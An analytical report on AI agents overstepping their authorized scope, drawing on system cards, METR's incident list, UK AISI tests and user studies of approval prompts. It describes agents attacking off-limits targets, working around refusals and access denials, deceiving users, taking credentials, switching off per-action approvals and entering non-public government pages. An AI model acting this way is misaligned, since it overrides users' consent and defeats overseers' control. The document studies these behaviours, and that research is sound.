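The size of the effect depends on the tasks. For GLM-4.6, the difference was 17.1 points on the 76 tasks that Qu and colleagues picked by hand, but 2.6 points on a larger set of 500, where they also varied four other features. A human who rechecked 50 runs agreed with only about three in four of the automatic verdicts of overstepping, so the measured rates are probably somewhat too high. All the false alarms came from one category of task.

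The choice of product had a larger effect. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. Across the models, OpenHands finished 74.8% of its tasks, against 69.9% to 73.5% for the other products. Its figures leave out runs that hit the time limit, which makes them look slightly better, but they don't suggest that stopping to ask greatly reduced the amount of work finished. That weakens the complaint that a narrow approval makes delegation pointless, at least for short coding jobs.

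OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, describes a test in which written limits had an even larger effect. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a fully simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

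A written limit therefore removed nearly all of the overstepping, but someone has to think of it first, as Andrew Bird did not.

UK AISI ran into the same problem by accident, this time on the live internet. In 2026 it declared a security incident after its agents acted outside the bounds of a test. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions in 10 of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The agents were meant to stay within a simulated network, but according to OpenAI, nobody had told them how they could and couldn't use the open internet. The institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

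Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some prompts were misconfigured, but this does not excuse every case. It also reports that some agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

### Knowing the limit and crossing it

Showing whether an agent knew it was overstepping takes evidence about its reasoning, which comparing the computer's state before and after a run can't provide. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collects such cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. They come from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* dates to May 2026.

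METR grades each case on how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond its intended scope and on what it did to avoid detection. This excludes cases where the agent honestly misread its scope or never noticed a limit. Matt Robb's keyboard sale wouldn't qualify, because he had set the permission to "Always". The Sepolia case looks much closer to qualifying, because the model weighed the ethics before it used a stranger's account. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the use of resources the agent was not meant to use as an example of overreach.

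The 44 cases are a collection, and nobody can turn them into a rate.

- Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests. METR picked the ones it found most interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating.
- Twenty-four come from public documents, which a language model searched for METR. Twenty-one of these are from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.
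- Two come from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it believes most of the public cases happened during real use. The large share from Anthropic may reflect what Anthropic publishes more than how its agents behave. METR can't rule out that companies failed to notice or report worse incidents. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to score severity, and seven of the cases involve that model.

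In 25 of the 44 cases the agent combined overreach with some form of deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. It never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine checks that go beyond reading the agent's closing message could have caught every case.

OpenAI's system card describes two tests that start just after an agent has been blocked. In the first, another model has refused a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the second, a message in the work environment, such as an access denial, has blocked the agent. Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

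The refusal is clearer evidence of knowing overreach, because the agent was told what it may not do. A denial of access can look like a technical fault, and people sometimes treat it as one, so some of the 64% may be agents that saw a barrier but did not recognize it as a prohibition. OpenAI adds that these were mostly low-stakes situations.

In the UK institute's simulation, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in its written reasoning every time in a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, and it often went on to violate that scope. It often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, including cases where it had identified them as automated in its reasoning. In those cases, the agent recognized that it needed an answer and continued without one, so they can't be explained by a misreading or a missed limit.

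A large middle ground remains between misreading an instruction and defying it. OpenAI found that misaligned behavior in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish combined with a permissive reading of instructions, in which anything not "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" is allowed. An agent that reasons this way has noticed the question of scope and answered it in its own favor. A written prohibition rules out that reading, which explains why a single explicit sentence had such a strong effect in the simulation.

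Misreadings are the easiest failure to isolate, because a tester can vary how exactly the request names its object and hold everything else fixed. To tell whether an agent missed a limit or knew about it, a tester needs either paired instructions, with and without the limit, or access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so the absence of such information is weaker evidence than it used to be.

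### Do newer models overstep less?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The company's own tests are consistent with this claim, but a later result from the UK institute is not. The Next Web reported that result on September 28 in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

| What the test counted | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
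|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refused command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or denial of access | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assignment | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, without a confirmation policy | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
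| Completed an unrequested attack on outside targets, all simulated | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned them. It developed the third after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That test uses extremely hard cybersecurity problems, some perhaps impossible, and places an easier but off-limits target nearby.

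The planted-target test and the UK simulation both put a model under pressure on a hard exercise, but their results point in opposite directions. Differences in skill may explain part of the gap. The institute counts only attacks that the model completed, so a weaker model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it was. Sol's 6.3% could therefore leave out unsuccessful attempts. The institute's figure for Astra comes from a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, and it shouldn't be averaged with the 12% in the system card, which comes from an earlier round of testing.

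Astra also often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly recognizes a fake, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence about real use. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model that knows it is being tested may also behave better than usual, which would make the results in the OpenAI rows look better as well.

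Greater skill didn't guarantee restraint in the AM-Bench runs either. GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller version, Luna, led the five models when the instructions were complete, but on average across the incomplete versions, Sol came fourth and Luna last.

The improvement in OpenAI's own tests did not simply continue with its newest model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 28) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A press account of unpublished tests is thin evidence of how often this happened, but views one and four depend on an agent's ability to stay within its scope, and OpenAI evidently took the problem seriously enough to hold back a product.

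### From test runs to a trip to Lisbon

Almost all of these numbers come from tests or internal runs, and many come from conditions that testers chose for their difficulty. UK AISI switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, OpenAI tested restrictions without its usual system-level safeguards, and Ji and colleagues turned off confirmation requests. An agent asked to book a train should not be expected to attack a stranger's server in anything close to 29.2% of cases. The tests show what a model may do when a task is difficult, the limit is unstated and no outside safeguard intervenes.

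OpenAI ran a simulation closer to everyday use, based on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Sol and Astra produce a new ending. A monitor flagged bad behavior and graded it from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level, about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Neither received a grade 4.

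A rate of one in 1,600 is reassuring for a single task but less so for a company that runs a million. The rate covers only the last turn of each conversation, so it leaves out the earlier chances to overstep in a long task. Milder flags were more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. The monitor also found Astra searching for credentials more often than Sol, against the general trend.

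Two of the serious cases involved limits that nobody had written down. When an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a service's secret credential and used it to read messages. When another employee asked for a helper that would run hourly to fix failing tests and merge the results, Astra gave the helper more permissions than the job needed and turned off the approval required for each action. View four depends on triggers staying in place, and here the agent removed them.

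The Medicare case, named after Australia's public health insurance scheme, began with a task as harmless as Bird's gym class. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an internal model had trouble finding public statistics it was researching and got into non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and has since tightened isolation, internet access and monitoring for similar evaluations. It isn't clear from the public account whether the model mistook the pages for public ones or knew they weren't, so the case can't be sorted into any of the three failures.

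The results most relevant to the Lisbon user come from OpenAI's tests in office software, which cover email, web browsing and sales tools. The tasks deliberately include ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when it must stop for approval, such as before some purchases and messages. This policy is a written version of view four's list of triggers, and users get it by default.

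| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The written triggers prevented about four in five of the older model's unauthorized transactions. Astra avoided most of them without the policy and gained less from it. Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorized transaction in 4.3% of the tests that could lead to one, so a user who cares about the €900 limit still has reason to let payment software enforce it.

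The policy had no measurable effect on Astra's disclosure of data. A budget can't catch disclosure either, so the remaining safeguard is to give the agent less data.

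## Does asking again produce a real decision?

A confirmation policy can make an agent stop, but the user still has to read the question, understand it and sometimes refuse. If the Lisbon user taps "approve" on the €980 rebooking without looking, the second approval records their agreement but doesn't protect anyone.

Surveys record what people say they would allow, and product logs record what they click, but neither shows whether people notice a bad step when an agent presents one. To find out, researchers have to plant a mistake and see whether people catch it.

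### What people say they would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked American adults to train an imaginary personal assistant. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded two for invalid answers. The scenario was set in 2049, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether language models can imitate people's privacy choices.

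The participants first answered questions about privacy, which the researchers hoped would make them more careful. They then read requests to the assistant about things like travel, banking, fitness and films. They answered five questions about which tools or data the assistant would need, and twenty about whether it could share particular data with a particular app. The choices for those twenty were: always share, yes but ask me next time, no but ask me next time, and never share. In five of the twenty, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Every permission question included a warning that this might happen.

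Almost everyone (95.1%) chose "always share" at least once. The paper also gives a figure of 82.8%, which matches the questions where the assistant asked only for what it needed. On questions where it asked for data it didn't need, the figure was 74.4%. Part of that drop may be because people saw fewer of those questions and so had fewer chances to pick "always share". But the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% despite the fewer chances, so the assistant's mistakes probably made people warier.

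Participants still shared a lot of unneeded data. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that about 90% did so in at least some scenarios, but in the paper only 3.0% never did. The 90% figure describes those who overshared on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. No participant got every permission right.

People did pay attention to the kind of task. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests, 36.0% of travel requests and 22.2% of finance requests. They also made a sensible distinction within travel, choosing it for 43.9% of requests involving their calendar but only 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant was looking for things like passport scans.

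The researchers also compared each permission with what the participant had earlier said the task needed. When participants mistook unneeded data for necessary data, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly saw that the task didn't need it, they still shared it in 37.6% of cases, so recognizing that a request goes too far doesn't always lead to a refusal. The researchers counted any unneeded sharing as an error, even of something as harmless as the name of a Slack workspace, so some of these participants may not have minded sharing the data.

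Participants in this study liked the idea of being asked again, but they had nothing at stake and no job to finish. When they and the researchers agreed that the task needed the data, the most common answer was "yes, but ask me next time" (47.1%), ahead of "always share" (41.8%).

### What people click

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may not be real, but both are very high.

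The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval. A plan describes what the agent will build, while a prompt might show a single line of code to run. Developers may also reject a plan just to get a better one, so a rejection doesn't always mean the agent overstepped.

Many users had reduced the number of questions they saw. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the questions that users still saw. People in Wu's survey wanted to be asked again next time, but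 most users who faced real prompts turned off at least some of them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each action and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

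Developers' reasons for interrupting Claude have little to do with authority. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some cases of overstepping may fall under "excessive". Developers who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to stay, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from others leaving.

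Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it asked for approval before acting. Nearly all of this is software work, where a developer can run the result to check it, which a traveler can't do with a hotel booking.

### What people notice

Before Anthropic turned on automatic approval by default, it paid for an experiment on manual approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5%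 after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk, which would make them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which would make them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a poor result for manual review, because it was introducing a replacement. Even so, the true figure would have to be several times higher for manual prompts to look dependable.

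Reading more carefully doesn't always help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising agents, found that participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their defect detection rate varied a lot. Dhanorkar (2026) describes one likely reason in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Developers find agent-written code hard to review, so some treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct.

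Better displays have helped less than one might expect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface built to help people find an agent's errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In another study the paper cites, the way people supervised an agent had more effect on how many problematic actions they encountered than on their ability to correct them.

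An agent's choice also directs the user's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw agents on websites with manipulative designs. Four admitted they looked only at the item the agent selected and missed the tricks applied to other products. A Lisbon user who sees "Book this fare?" is likely to check the fare and overlook the €35 membership attached to it.

Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the information the user needs to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do, for example because it named a script without showing its contents. (A few reports fall into both groups.) Because the study covers only reports of damage, it can't show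 how often prompts prevent it. But even an attentive user can't catch a problem the prompt doesn't show, and according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line.

### When people want the agent to pause

Users of consumer agents often have the opposite complaint, that the agent doesn't ask until it has finished. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use three agents for jobs such as planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, they usually searched the record from the start for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo everything after that point.

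The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for placing checkpoints. For each possible gap between two checks, the formula adds the time a check takes to the time the user would lose to a mistake, weighted by the chance of a mistake at each step. A program picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. Small error rates compound quickly, so an agent that gets each of eight shopping steps right 87.5% of the time completes the whole list correctly only about 34% of the time.

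In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Thirty-nine people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Each check was also 38% shorter, since people had less to look over.

Intermediate checks reduced the time lost to early mistakes by about 29% and to mistakes in the middle by about 2%, but increased the time lost to late ones by 4.5%. This supports asking the Lisbon user about refunds and memberships at the start.

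Participants said they wanted more checks on elaborate jobs like planning a trip and few on adding groceries to a cart, although agents often made mistakes with shopping carts. Their preference makes sense if they were thinking about how serious a mistake would be. Zhou and colleagues count only time, so in their formula a wrong flight is worse than a wrong brand of flour only if it takes longer to fix. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, too, participants were happy to hand over routine work but wanted to make important choices themselves, such as financial decisions that are hard to reverse. They also expected the agent to ask when several options were reasonable. That is close to view four's list of triggers.

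These results may make pausing look more useful than it is in ordinary life. Six of the seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. People whose agents are usually right have much less reason to check. The formula also assumes that each step is either correct or incorrect, but improvised steps often don't fit either category. In the first study, an agent planning a trip sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants found it hard to decide whether that was an error.

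### Habit or sound judgment

A 97% acceptance rate could mean that people click without looking, or that they look and correctly conclude that nearly every step is fine.

The log alone isn't enough to tell these apart. If people refuse only the steps they object to, the share of prompts they refuse is p × d, using the terms from view four's asking rule. Here that share is 3%. If users notice every bad step (d = 1), then 3% of the steps were bad. If they are as inattentive as the vendor's testers (d = 0.136), then about 22% were bad.

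A company can still use the 3% refusal rate to judge whether the questions are worth asking. If each question costs the user €3, the questions pay for themselves when each refusal prevents an average loss of more than €100. The log doesn't show how many harmful actions the questions fail to stop.

Several facts suggest that people use sound judgment when they respond to prompts. Most of what agents do is harmless, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public interface for developers appear irreversible. The people who accept 97% of prompts also reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to say no. Wu's participants were much less willing to share their bank details than their taste in films.

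Other evidence supports the habit explanation. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. The testers' decline over a session also looks like habit, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous whenever they appeared.

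Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weak evidence that automatic review is safer, because a model did the grading, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and people who choose manual approval may give their agents different work. But manual approval did fail to stop some seriously harmful actions.

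The two readings are compatible. A user who has checked fifty prompts and found nothing wrong has good reason to expect the fifty-first to be fine, and saves time by not reading it. That expectation is right about the average step, but it creates a habit that lets the rare bad one through. Even if the user genuinely approved the first fifty, their click on the fifty-first shows only that they trusted the agent.

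A better experiment would insert fake requests of varying seriousness at random points in real users' sessions and block them even if the user approved. Users who judge each step should refuse far more often as the requests get more serious, and their refusal rate should change little over the session. If they are clicking from habit, seriousness should barely affect refusals, which should fall as the number of prompts grows. The company could also record how long people look at each prompt and how often they later undo a step they approved. Anthropic's experiment tested only clearly dangerous commands, so it can show refusals falling over a session but not whether they depend on seriousness.

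### Letting software answer

If users miss most bad steps, a company can have software check the steps instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews the riskier actions before they run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The company is extending it to most of its Claude apps, according to an update dated October 22.

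The checker does a little worse on real cases. In an earlier test on 52 actions where an agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

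Anthropic's position is close to the narrow view of consent. It instructs its checker to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not a request. Under that rule, if Andrew Bird only asked about the waitlist, his agent had no permission to act on it. But like the physician in *Mohr*, the checker can't agree to a step for someone else, so a step it allows isn't a new approval.

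Wu and colleagues suggest a different substitute, software that predicts the user's own answer. Their model learns from a person's earlier choices and those of similar people, and it was right 85.1% of the time. But it would have shared the data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had chosen "never share". Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only if it was confident, but that left about three quarters of the decisions to the user.

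Both approaches would leave people with fewer questions, which could lead them to consider each one more carefully. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area where mistakes can't spread, cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining 16% more carefully.

The agent also has to respect a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies permission. If the Lisbon user refuses the membership, the agent may look for another cheap fare, but it shouldn't propose the same membership under a different name. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells Claude to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

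### How attentive the Lisbon user has to be

Under the asking rule, a question is worth its cost when d is at least c ÷ (p × L). With the illustrative figures from view four and a cost of €3 per question, the minimum values of d for three of the Lisbon steps are as follows.

| Question | Expected loss without asking (p × L) | Lowest d that justifies a €3 question |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable fare | €12.80 | 0.23 |
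| Membership, counted over a year | €21.00 | 0.14 |
| Rebooking at €980 | €102.00 | 0.03 |

If the user were as inattentive as the testers were late in a session (0.05), only the rebooking question would be worth asking. At the testers' early rate (0.17), the membership question would be too. The refund question wouldn't be worth asking later at either rate, which is another reason to ask it while the user is still writing the request.

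A traveler would probably do better than the testers did. Recognizing a dangerous shell command takes expertise and some effort, but "this would bring the total to €980, over your limit of €900" is easy to understand without either. The Lisbon user would also see only two messages rather than fifty. But none of these studies measured how often people catch a bad step in a purchase or an email that an agent is about to send, so a designer who assumes a high d for such questions is guessing.

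Designers can also limit the damage from a careless click. *Options, Not Clicks* tested prompts in which "Always Allow" applied only within a boundary, such as one folder or email addresses at one company. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, where "Always Allow" covered everything the tool could do. The study had only 16 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If Meta had offered Matt Robb a version of "Always" that covered only replying to buyers, the $600 offer would still have needed his approval.
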